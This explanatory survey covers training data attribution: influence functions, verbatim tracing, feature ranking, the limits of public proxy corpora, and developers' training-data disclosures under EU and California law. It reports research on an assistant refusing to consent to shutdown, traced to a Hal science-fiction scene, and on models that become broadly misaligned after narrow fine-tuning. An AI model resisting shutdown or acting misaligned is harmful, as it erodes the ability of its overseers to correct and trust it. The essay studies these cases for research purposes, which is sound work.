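# Training data missing from public corpora, and the errors it causes in tracing model behavior

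## How behavior is traced to training data, and why proxy corpora are used

Training data attribution estimates which training examples caused a model's behavior, and how much each contributed. The behavior may be a fact that a language model recites, a word it overuses, or a plea not to be shut down. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a test query, the training set and the trained model, and returns a score for each training example. Most developers do not publish the training set, so outside researchers often search a public collection of text instead, called a proxy corpus. What they find depends on how much of the real training data the proxy contains.

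### What each stage of training uses

A language model is a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages, each using different data. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because the institute released the data for every stage.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of almost six trillion tokens called Dolma 3. Web pages make up 76 percent of it, academic PDFs about 14 percent and code from GitHub about 7 percent. The web pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly crawls and archives billions of pages.

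In late pretraining, or mid-training, the model continues to learn next-token prediction. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes this stage as training on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, decays. Olmo 3's mixture contains 100 billion tokens and is very different from a web crawl, since more than half of it is math problems, question-and-answer pairs, and step-by-step reasoning written by models, including other developers' models such as Gemini and QwQ. The model then trains briefly on long documents so that it can handle more text at once.

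The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an instruct model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, which are prompts paired with finished answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and shifts the weights so that the preferred kind becomes more likely. Some developers train directly on the pairs, while others first train a reward signal on them and then optimize the model against it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows most of the Olmo 3 recipe, uses 2.1 million demonstrations and 150,000 preference pairs for post-training.

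In reinforcement learning, unlike the other training stages, the model writes the answers it learns from. The developer supplies prompts and a way to score the answers, such as a program that checks a math result. Much of the text the model learns from at this stage did not exist before training began, so no corpus collected in advance could contain it.

### Matching text, comparing gradients, ranking by features

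All attribution rests on what *LMD3* (Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues, 2024) calls the data attribution hypothesis, the belief that a specific behavior comes from a specific set of training examples. The paper notes that this assumes the set is small compared with the whole corpus. Methods differ in how they look for these examples.

The most direct way to trace a model's output to its training data is to search the data for the model's own words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for the earlier OLMo models, searching 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in about four and a half seconds per answer. Its index sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. The system finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur verbatim in the training data and keeps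 the least probable ones, which tend to be long or unusual. It fetches up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them with BM25, a standard search-engine score for shared words. When a model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, the system returned pages containing the same clause. Liu and colleagues warn against reading such a page as the cause of the output.

Verbatim search also becomes less reliable when small edits are made to the text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. It did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source was 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method's. Each changed name splits the snippet into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer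 ranks first.

Influence functions estimate a training document's causal effect, meaning how the model's output would change if the developer had left that document out of training or given it more weight. Measuring this directly would take a new training run for every document, so the method uses gradients computed at the weights the model already has. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, showing how a small change to each weight would change the model's error on some text.

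The derivation is short. Give document *z* a little extra weight ε in training. The best weights then move, to a first approximation, by −ε times the inverse Hessian times the document's gradient. Multiplying that movement by the query's gradient gives the change in the model's error on the query. Deleting the document corresponds to ε = −1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples, so the two minus signs cancel. Apart from the constant 1/*N*, the estimated rise in error after deletion is the influence score:

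$$
I(z,q)=\nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\;H^{-1}\;\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)
$$

Here θ\* stands for the trained weights, *q* for the query (the behavior to explain), and *L* for the loss, which is high when the model assigns a text low probability.

- ∇L(*q*, θ\*) is the query's gradient: how the loss on the query responds to each weight.
- ∇L(*z*, θ\*) is the document's gradient, the same quantity for the candidate document.
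- *H* is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse shrinks directions in which the rest of the data holds the weights firmly in place, and enlarges directions in which they can move freely.

A large positive score means that training on *z* made the query text more likely. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) uses this sign convention. Other papers put a minus sign in front because they report the effect of adding weight to a document.

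The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. The crudest shortcut ignores it and compares the two gradients directly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used a finer approximation that treats each layer separately and was applied to models with up to 52 billion weights. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach. Grosse and colleagues accept that their scores apply to a more local question, in which a penalty keeps the weights close to where training left them.

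The best-known query from Grosse and colleagues was an assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top-ranked text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer, Hal, pleads with its crew to stay. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 texts shared only short strings with the query, such as "continue" and "existing". The science-fiction scene may partly explain the refusal, but the search covered only a fraction of the pretraining text. It also could not show any effect of post-training, because Grosse and colleagues computed influence on pretrained models, while the assistant that gave the answer was fine-tuned.

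Influence scores are also imperfect when the corpus contains the true source, so missing data does not explain every tracing error. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a corpus and another on the same corpus with every sentence containing a chosen grammatical pattern or fact removed, to confirm that those sentences had taught the model that pattern or fact. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain it.

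A third approach uses the model's internal activity. Researchers can split this activity into features, which are directions that respond to recognizable things such as sarcasm or a villain's voice, and then rank documents by how strongly they activate a given feature. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue for using features because a single query tends to pull in documents that merely resemble its wording. They first replace the query's loss in the influence formula with a feature's activation. They then simplify the formula by treating the Hessian as the identity matrix, dropping the terms that connect activations to weights, and dropping the comparison with what the model would have written anyway. The result measures how far the document's activation points along the feature. On 1,000 examples it took 57 seconds, against 1,161 for influence functions. However,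 the simplified measure also gives high scores to text close to the model's existing output, which would teach the model little.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, applied this kind of ranking to models that become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad advice. They first tested whether the features affected behavior, and found that turning up one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time. They then ranked a million web pages by average activation, and pages about villains, domination and manipulation came near the top. The intervention shows that the feature can cause the behavior, but the ranking, as Vetter and colleagues acknowledge, shows only a correlation between a feature and some pages.

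### Why researchers use a proxy corpus

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026) sorts models into proprietary ones, open-weight ones, and the few fully open ones, whose data, code and training logs are also public. A proxy corpus is a public text collection that researchers search or score in place of a model's undisclosed training data. Proxy studies usually examine open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen or Gemma. Anyone can download the weights of these models, which is enough to compute gradients and activations, but the developers do not release the training documents.

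Dolma 3 is a natural choice of proxy corpus because its web portion comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots reaching to the end of 2024, and its builders publish a sample of about 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power. It is still one developer's selection, since Ettinger and colleagues filtered some 250 billion documents for language and quality and then removed duplicates, leaving under ten billion, nearly all in English. Vetter and colleagues took a million pages from the web part of the sample, in equal numbers from 24 topics, as a proxy for the pretraining data of four models, which is not public. They reason that the real corpora also draw heavily on web crawls and so probably have similar content. They do not know whether any retrieved page was in a model's training data, so they limit their conclusion to the kind of content that may have shaped a feature.

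The study by Zhang and colleagues excludes cases where the training data is missing. They argue that missing data breaks the definition of the task, which is to measure what individual training examples contributed. They consider a missing model less damaging, because a researcher can train a similar network on the same data and still score the real examples. The formula yields a score for any document, whether or not it was in the training set, so getting a score doesn't show that the document was part of the training data.

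Text can reproduce much of the effect of a model's training data without having been part of it, so a good match proves little about origin. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. They fine-tuned a small model to sort news stories into four classes, then set the news data aside. They used the fine-tuned model to label Wikipedia passages and picked those whose gradients pointed from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. A fresh copy of the original model trained on the picked passages reached 80 percent accuracy, compared with 66 percent for random passages and 88 percent for the real data.

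### Absent data, and how absent it is

Absent data is the part of a model's training data that the proxy corpus does not contain. Most of the concern is about five kinds. Licensed books and news are texts that developers obtain from publishers under contract, and open crawls largely miss them. Proprietary code is kept in private repositories. Human preference data records which of two or more answers a rater preferred. Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote, often from a human-written seed document. The outputs of other models enter through distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model.

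A proxy drawn from Dolma 3's pretraining mix lacks the chats and question-and-answer sets that Ettinger and colleagues reserve for later training stages. It also lacks paywalled PDFs, because the crawler that gathered the mix's PDFs does not bypass paywalls.

How much missing training data matters depends on what else is public. Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a corpus's support for a query as a quantity that increases with the number of similar texts in the corpus. They fine-tuned a model on data containing paraphrases of 1,000 exam questions, exact copies of them, or both. They report that paraphrases alone raised accuracy on those questions and that exact copies magnified the gain. A model can thus learn from near-copies part of what it would learn from the original, and the same measure of support is useful for judging a proxy corpus.

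In the mildest case, the exact text is missing but copies or quotations of it are public. For example, fan pages and reviews quote famous passages from a licensed novel, so a search finds the right words in the wrong document. In a more serious case, only text on the same subject is public. If a private program uses a library that has public tutorials, a trace will find the tutorials, which may have taught the model nothing about that program. In the most extreme case, nothing similar is public, as with a rater's choice between two answers. A trace still always ranks the closest public text highest, and crediting that text with behavior that other data produced is misattribution.

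### Origin and rate

Where a model could have learned a behavior is a separate question from why it shows that behavior as often as it does. The word "delve" illustrates the difference. Scientists used it before chatbots were common, though rarely, so a model could have learned it from public text. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) counts 0.58 uses per million words in 2020 and 8.50 in 2024.

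How often a model uses a word is harder to trace to a public corpus than where it could have learned the word. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same scientific abstracts. The base model used the adjective "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the instruct model 51.4 times. A search of Dolma 3 could turn up plausible sources for the word, but the web pages behind the base model cannot by themselves explain an increase that came after it was trained. Juzek and Ward suspected that human raters' preferences contributed to the increase. They recruited participants to compare pairs of abstracts in which one version contained more of the words that the instruct model favors, and participants chose that version 52.4 percent of the time. The participants were not Meta's own raters, and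 the instruct model had also been through other kinds of post-training, so the experiment makes preference data a likely source of the higher rate but does not prove it. The preference is so slight that a single comparison would hardly reveal it, and Juzek and Ward propose that training on many such comparisons entrenches it.

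## Three views of what a proxy corpus can show

Researchers disagree about what it means when a search of a public corpus turns up a plausible source for a model's behavior. Some take the retrieved text as a sample of the kind of writing that shaped the model. Others suspect that the text is incidental and that the real cause lies in data no crawl contains. A third group holds that only a search of the actual training set can count as attribution. These groups seldom argue with each other directly, and their positions mostly appear in limitations sections, problem definitions, and decisions about which models to study.

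### A sample of the right kind of text

Vetter and colleagues argue for proxy corpora in their work on models that become broadly harmful after narrow fine-tuning. The features behind the harmful answers exist before fine-tuning on bad advice, so the model must have acquired them in pretraining. They assume that each feature formed from documents similar in content to what it now responds to. Since web crawls dominate both the hidden and the public corpora, public pages that strongly activate the feature should resemble the ones that formed it. The public corpus need not contain the original pages, just as a survey sample can describe a population without including any particular member.

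For some purposes, knowing the kind of text is enough. Vetter and colleagues hope to help developers filter pretraining data, and because a filter removes a category of pages, it matters little whether one particular page was in the original corpus. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that a ranking of documents is useful only for the training run behind it, whereas researchers can test a property of the data on other corpora and other models. The paper also warns that a pattern a person sees in the top-ranked documents may not be what the model depended on, because shared vocabulary or a common source can produce the same scores. The paper is written for developers who can see their own data, and this warning applies even more to outsiders.

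Morris and colleagues avoid the question of membership by changing the goal. They look for public text that works as well for fine-tuning as the developer's own data. Stated formally, they want the dataset

$$
\mathcal{D}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{D}}\;\lVert\,\theta_f-\mathcal{T}(\theta_0,\mathcal{D})\,\rVert
$$

where θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, θ_f for the weights the developer released, and 𝒯(θ₀, 𝒟) for the weights that result from training on 𝒟. The real dataset appears nowhere in the formula. Any collection of text that leads from the old weights to the new ones is a perfect solution, even if it shares no document with what the developer used.

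Morris and colleagues also make the stronger claim that text selected this way recovers essential information about the real data. That doesn't follow from the formula, because two quite different datasets could move the weights in the same direction. Their approach also needs the weights from before and after training and some knowledge of the training procedure. Outsiders often have these for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining, so the argument supports proxy corpora most directly when the missing dataset is small and the starting weights are known.

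Researchers can also use a proxy corpus without tracing a model's behavior to individual pages. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, ask models about obscure facts on which web sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or 27, 1910. They count the documents supporting each version and compare the counts with the versions that models recall. Most of the models they test have undisclosed training data, so the public counts stand in for what each model encountered. Pan and colleagues present the results as associations. This use requires only that the proxy contain the competing versions in roughly the same proportions as the training data.

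That requirement is weaker than having the right documents, but a proxy corpus can still fail to meet it, because two developers can start from the same crawl and keep very different parts of it. Pan and colleagues draw their questions from pages that a standard quality filter would discard, so many models probably learned the facts being tested from other pages, if they learned them at all.

### A bystander to the real cause

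Similarity between two web crawls doesn't help with data that neither contains. Juzek and Ward attribute the overuse of words like "nuanced" to raters' preferences, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes an odd habit of its models to a reward signal. Neither account is about proxy corpora, but if they are right, searching public text for the cause of these habits will return pages that had little to do with how often the habits appear.

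Juzek and Ward compare the base and instruct versions of Llama, whose word use diverged only after pretraining. They single out human feedback because they know of no evidence that the other steps between the two versions, such as training on demonstrations, tool use and safety, cause word overuse.

Juzek and Ward also consider why raters might favor such words. The cause could be the raters' age, region or dialect, or the task itself, if people skimming unfamiliar text treat certain words as a sign of quality. A crawl contains no record of any of this. But Juzek and Ward cite evidence that nearly all of the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots arrived, so a search of the crawl would find many genuine examples. The mistake is easy to miss because the retrieved pages are real and relevant, and may even have taught the model the word.

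OpenAI could make a different comparison, between answers written with and without ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. Its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the mentions clustered in the "Nerdy" answers. OpenAI reasoned that a broad internet trend should have spread more evenly. It found that the reward signal for that personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing creature words. The habit then appeared in answers without the personality too, and OpenAI describes how reusing such answers as training data could entrench it. By then the models were learning the habit from text, but that text was OpenAI's own fine-tuning data. A search of Dolma 3 would presumably return fantasy fiction and game guides instead.

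An outsider could have noticed the clustering, but only OpenAI could inspect the reward signal. Outsiders cannot inspect most preference data either, and Juzek and Ward complain that companies keep both the datasets and the procedures private.

There is also a general reason to expect post-training to matter more than its small size suggests. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that data encountered later in training has a larger influence on a model's behavior. If that holds across training stages as well as within them, outsiders are least likely to see the data that influences the model most.

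Public text may still be relevant. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the human-written pages they had retrieved did not reliably make models misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same pages did. They suggest that the pairs may attach a harmful persona formed in pretraining to the role of the assistant, rather than create a new one. If so, the result counts less against their use of a proxy corpus than it first appears to, because the public pages point toward where the persona came from. Data missing from the corpus would then explain why the assistant adopts it. The bystander argument is therefore more convincing about how often a behavior appears than about where the model could have learned it.

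### No attribution without the training set

The strictest view follows from Zhang and colleagues' definition of attribution as scoring the examples in the training set. Without that set, researchers have no list of examples to score. Zhang and colleagues say the usual task in that case is membership inference, estimating whether a given text was in the training set.

A definition can look like a mere choice of words, but this one has a consequence. Matlin and colleagues define the effect of removing a document *z* as

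$$
f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta)
$$

where *f* measures the behavior, θ stands for the trained weights, and θ₋z for the weights that training would have produced without *z*. If *z* was never in the training set, removing it changes nothing and the effect is zero, however closely the page resembles the model's output. An influence score for such a page can still be informative, but it estimates what would happen if a developer added the page to the training data. Matlin and colleagues warn that removing a document, changing its weight and replacing a whole mixture are separate questions, and that an estimate for one does not carry over to the others. So a proxy study can use the same formula as an attribution study and still answer a different question.

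Biderman and colleagues define the task in much the same way, and point out that the question is ambiguous even when the training data is available. A researcher might ask what would change if the developer reshuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected one particular training run. The answers can differ because the order of the data affects the result. A page from a proxy corpus has no position in that order, so a researcher cannot ask the second question about it.

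Zhang and colleagues set the missing-data case aside partly because they expect it to become less common. They cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, and two American bills that would require disclosure of data sources. A summary would help an outsider judge how well a proxy fits but would not supply the individual documents that their definition requires.

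Liu and colleagues apply the same standard in OLMoTrace, which matches a model's output against all of its pretraining, mid-training and post-training data. They offer the system for any model whose provider has all of that data. They contrast it with a Gemini app feature that shows search results similar to parts of an answer. They write that these results are less useful for scientific exploration because Google's search index changes in real time and is not identical to Gemini's training data.

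Other researchers took similar positions in 2026. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) excludes Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek because their developers do not release pretraining data. It also excludes some models, such as Amber, whose developers publish a script for collecting the data instead of the data. Rerunning a script takes substantial resources and may not produce the same corpus, since links die and pages change. Yet the study uses only samples of the training corpora, because analyzing them in full would take too much computation. Its standard therefore depends more on whether each document is known to have been part of training than on whether the corpus is complete.

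*Project Greenhouse* (2026) emphasizes that researchers who have the corpus can change the data, train again and see whether the behavior changes. This links data to behavior more firmly than any search. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) take a milder position. They consider open weights enough for testing and comparing models and for many questions about how a model works inside. They say that questions about the role of training data often also require the data, intermediate versions of the model, or gradients. Because they say "often", their position leaves some room for studies like the one by Vetter and colleagues.

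A researcher who accepts this strict view can study Olmo, whose data is public, but can't trace the behavior of Llama or Qwen to their training data. Applying findings about Olmo to Llama means arguing from resemblance again, this time between models instead of between corpora.

### Where the views part

There is little dispute about individual documents, since Vetter and colleagues agree they cannot tell whether any model trained on a page they retrieved. The disagreement is about weaker claims, such as that stories about villains helped form a harmful persona. Whether a proxy corpus can support such a claim depends on four questions.

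1. How much of the training data is absent? Inferring from one crawl to another is safest when the hidden corpus is mostly web text and the behavior dates from pretraining. Outsiders often can't check either condition. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, points out that the size of a corpus does not establish where its contents came from or in what proportions. Knowing that a developer used a crawl also leaves open what the developer kept.

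2. What do attribution methods return when the true source is absent? If they return text of the same kind, a claim about kinds can survive the loss of the source. If they return text that merely shares words or format with the output, the claim fails too, and the ranking may look just as convincing.

3. Does each kind of absent data have a public substitute? If only some kinds do, a proxy corpus could be a fair guide to one behavior and useless for another behavior of the same model.

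4. Can outsiders detect the error? A test that separated true sources from close resemblances would make it unnecessary to rule out every proxy study in advance. Without one, a researcher could name the right kind of text and have no way of knowing it.

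## How much training data lies outside public corpora

Outsiders cannot tell what share of a closed model's training data is missing from a public corpus. Developers' official filings confirm which kinds of data they use but give almost no amounts. The best figures come from open-weight models, whose developers often publish token counts. Synthetic text alone can account for trillions of tokens in these models. For licensed text, private code and human preferences, outsiders have to rely mostly on news of contracts, court findings and boxes ticked in those filings.

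### What developers have to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires public summaries of training data, which must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out their format. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025. Regulators gained the power to enforce it a year later, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

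How much a developer must reveal depends on the kind of data. It must name any public dataset that makes up more than 3 percent of the public data it used for that type of content, and list the web domains that supplied the most material. For licensed data, it only has to say whether it has such agreements and what types of content they cover, such as text or images, because the Commission reasons that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. It must name the models that generated its synthetic data if they are on the market. Human-labeled data falls under "other sources", where a short description is enough. The Commission does not require the proportions of the mixture, and it asks for total size only within three broad bands, the highest of which starts at ten trillion tokens for text.

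The table compares these requirements with two filings, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

| Kind of data | EU requirement | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed books and news | Yes or no, and type of content | "Other": partnerships that may include access to archives | Yes, without names; also "acquired physical texts" |
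| Private code | No category of its own | Users' interactions with products such as Codex; unnamed private datasets | Coding sessions, where users allow it; unnamed private datasets |
| Human preference data | Short description | Data that OpenAI and its vendors create | Mentioned among the types of text, without an amount |
| Synthetic data | Names of models on the market, description of others | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal models | "Large language models" and other types, some unreleased |
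| Outputs of other developers' models | Same as for synthetic data | Unnamed third-party models | Not specified |

Both companies put their text in the highest band, and Common Crawl is the only large public dataset that either identifies by name.

California's AB 2013 (*Civil Code section 3111*) took effect in January 2026. It lists twelve items for a "high-level summary" of training data, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their size in general ranges, whether the developer bought or licensed any of them, and whether it used synthetic data. OpenAI responded with five short paragraphs, *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which put the size of its datasets at "trillions of tokens" and name none of them. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, compares this summary with Anthropic's longer filing and finds that neither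 company identifies specific datasets.

California's law sets no specific penalty, according to Mondaq's *California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law Takes Effect*. Elon Musk's xAI is trying to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to disclose trade secrets. A judge refused to suspend it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). By July, the case had reached a federal appeals court.

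Compliance in Europe is also patchy. By December 2026, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run by a research group in Dublin, had listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but lack it. The group gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5's a C. Pleias 1.0, a set of models trained only on openly licensed data, got an A. Outsiders therefore learn the most about models like these, for which they have the least need of a proxy corpus.

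Even a carefully prepared summary would leave out much of what a proxy study needs. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that most developers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and that no developer had listed the websites it crawls. OpenAI's September filing still gives only types of site, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services. A researcher who wants a matching slice of Common Crawl therefore has to guess which snapshots to take and how to filter them.

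A list of datasets also does not show how heavily the developer used each one. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) is unusually open about this. Its web data comes mostly from Nemotron-CC, a public collection that Nvidia built from Common Crawl and sorted by quality. The developers trained on the highest-quality and synthetic portions several times. They also listed large medium-quality portions but set them to zero passes, so the model never trained on them. Someone with only the dataset names could not tell whether those hundreds of billions of tokens were used.

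### Books and news

The most detailed evidence on books comes from a lawsuit that three authors brought against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (June 2025) described how the company downloaded millions of copyrighted books from pirate sites and also bought print books, tore off the bindings and scanned every page. Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* puts the pirated books at over seven million and the scanned ones in the millions. Anthropic destroyed each print copy and kept the scan for internal use, according to passages of the order quoted in Authors Alliance's *Anthropic Wins on Fair Use for Training its LLMs* (2025).

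Anthropic's engineers assembled training sets from this library, so its size doesn't show how many books a given model was trained on. For a rough sense of scale, seven million books of 100,000 tokens each would come to 700 billion tokens, less than 7 percent of a corpus of more than ten trillion tokens.

The scanned half of the library is absent from public corpora because the scans never left the company. The pirated half was on the open internet, but anyone compiling a corpus for public release has strong legal reasons to avoid it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025) notes that OpenAI destroyed at least two other book datasets it had used for training, so even a researcher with full access to the company might now be unable to search them.

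News organizations have mostly sold access by contract. In 2024 OpenAI signed a deal with News Corp, the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, reportedly worth $250 million over five years, according to GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI*. The *New York Times* is suing OpenAI but licensed its journalism, recipes and sports coverage to Amazon in May 2025, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). That deal is reportedly worth $20 million to $25 million a year, according to CJR, a journalism review. *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), from the newsletter Media and the Machine, had counted 91 deals by June 2026, including some for images and audio.

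A license is weak evidence that a model trained on the text. When the news site Axios signed with OpenAI in January 2025, the agreement let ChatGPT use its articles to answer questions, with attribution and links, according to Digiday. A system can do that by looking up an article when a user asks, without any change to the model's weights. OpenAI's EU filing doesn't settle whether it trained on licensed text. For licensed data, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display content, access to non-public material such as archives, or both. It added that it does not pursue partnerships solely for publicly available data. If OpenAI did train on partners' material, it may well have used archives that no crawler could reach. Neither company disclosed in its filing how many tokens came from licensed sources.

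### Code and preference data

Public corpora contain a lot of code, but only from repositories that programmers chose to publish. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions its own internal repositories in its EU filing. Anthropic does say that it may train on data derived from employees' use of internal models. Its staff use those models to write software, so some of the company's own code could enter training this way.

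The amount of purchased code in training data is hard to determine. Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* mentions non-public datasets from businesses, which could include private software, and OpenAI's filing refers in equally general terms to datasets from third parties. Neither filing gives an amount of private code, purchased or otherwise.

Both companies are clearer about coding tools. OpenAI may train on interactions with Codex, its coding product, depending on users' settings. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, the company may train on coding sessions if the user allows it, after separating them from the user's identity. These sessions can contain private source code, a programmer's corrections and the model's attempts at a fix. A public repository would normally show only the finished program.

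Preference data is even harder to locate, because the EU template splits it across several sections. A user's thumbs-up counts as user data, a paid rater's choice as "other sources", and a model's judgment as synthetic data. Anthropic uses all three. It lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, collects feedback from users, and gives Claude written principles such as "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". OpenAI describes in its filing how it and its vendors create training data, partly with experienced professionals, but does not use the term "preference data". In its California filing, it also mentions human trainers and researchers.

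Neither company gives the number of comparisons, raters or tokens. Open models offer only a loose guide. The Olmo-style recipe described earlier used 150,000 preference pairs, which is tiny compared with a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens, but a commercial developer with many millions of users could collect far more.

### Synthetic text and the models that write it

Synthetic data is the only kind of missing data for which developers regularly publish totals. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports about ten trillion synthetic tokens for a family of open models, close to half of the 22 trillion on which most of the larger models trained. DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated over eight trillion synthetic tokens for another open model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). That model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mixture.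 The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), on a Korean model, gives 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens out of about 19.7 trillion.

Much of this text was derived from public text. About 6.5 trillion of DatologyAI's tokens are web text that a model rephrased. Nvidia did the same with pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots and obtained 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). A proxy corpus drawn from Common Crawl could contain many of the original pages but not the rephrased text used for training.

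Other synthetic data has no close human-written counterpart. The K2-Horizon developers generated worked reasoning for 250 million math problems and wrote 259 million programming tasks, partly to supply content that is scarce or missing on the web. They did not check the math solutions against reference answers or run the generated code, so models trained on the corpus may learn mistakes that appear on no public page. *Kimi K2* (2025), from an unrelated developer, describes a post-training stage that includes large-scale synthesis of agentic data, which consists of examples of a model using tools to work through tasks.

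Training on synthetic text from another developer's model is a form of distillation. Open-weight developers often name the teacher model. Nvidia used Qwen3, a Chinese open-weight model, for its rephrasing. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes an Nvidia instruction dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models generated. The Olmo 3 data discussed earlier included text from Google's Gemini.

Licensing is one reason for this openness. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that Nvidia dataset must comply with the Qwen and DeepSeek licenses, so the identity of the teacher has legal consequences. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a Japanese team rebuilt a math corpus over licensing concerns. The original pipeline used Meta's Llama 3.1 to select and rewrite web pages. The team feared that Llama's license would conflict with an open-source release, so they replaced the model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.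 The new corpus has more documents than the original but fewer tokens, so the choice of teacher and source pages affected the data as well as its licensing.

Closed developers disclose less about their sources. OpenAI names three of its own models and refers to unnamed third-party ones. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), filed under the California law, lists "synthetic distilled data" among the company's sources. A developer that copied a rival's outputs without permission would have a strong reason to omit the rival's name. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models without permission. Even if such an accusation is correct, outside researchers can't learn from it which outputs to add to a proxy corpus.

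### Absent from one corpus, public in another

Some of the data missing from a web-based proxy is free to download. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70 percent of the model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus comes from Nvidia's public Nemotron releases, which combine web text with synthetic text. The German and English model draws on the same releases, so a researcher studying either model could search much of the actual synthetic data. A proxy built only from Dolma 3's web pages would miss this data, but the choice of proxy would be the cause.

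Some preference data is also public. The Allen Institute released the comparisons it used for Olmo 3. These show the kinds of choices that shape a model in post-training, but they can't replace another company's records, because different instructions to raters can produce different preferences. By searching them, researchers would at least avoid treating web pages as the only possible source of a model's behavior.

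Public crawls may contain more paywalled news than the licensing deals suggest. The Dublin group cites a 2025 report in *The Atlantic* that Common Crawl ignored paywalls. If so, a crawl may hold articles that a publisher also licensed to a developer. A researcher who found the exact text in the crawl still wouldn't know whether the model learned it from the crawl, the licensed archive or both. The source could be decisive for a question about copyright or payment, though it hardly matters for one about wording.

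Model-written text also gets into crawls when people publish it. Dolma 3's snapshots run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, and the sharp rise of "delve" in scientific writing suggests that chatbots had already influenced much public text by then. A recent crawl can therefore contain indirect traces of a closed model's training. But if a model often uses a phrase because of private training data, and people post its answers online, a later search may wrongly identify those answers as the phrase's source. Restricting the search to pages from before the model's release excludes its own output, but not text from earlier models.

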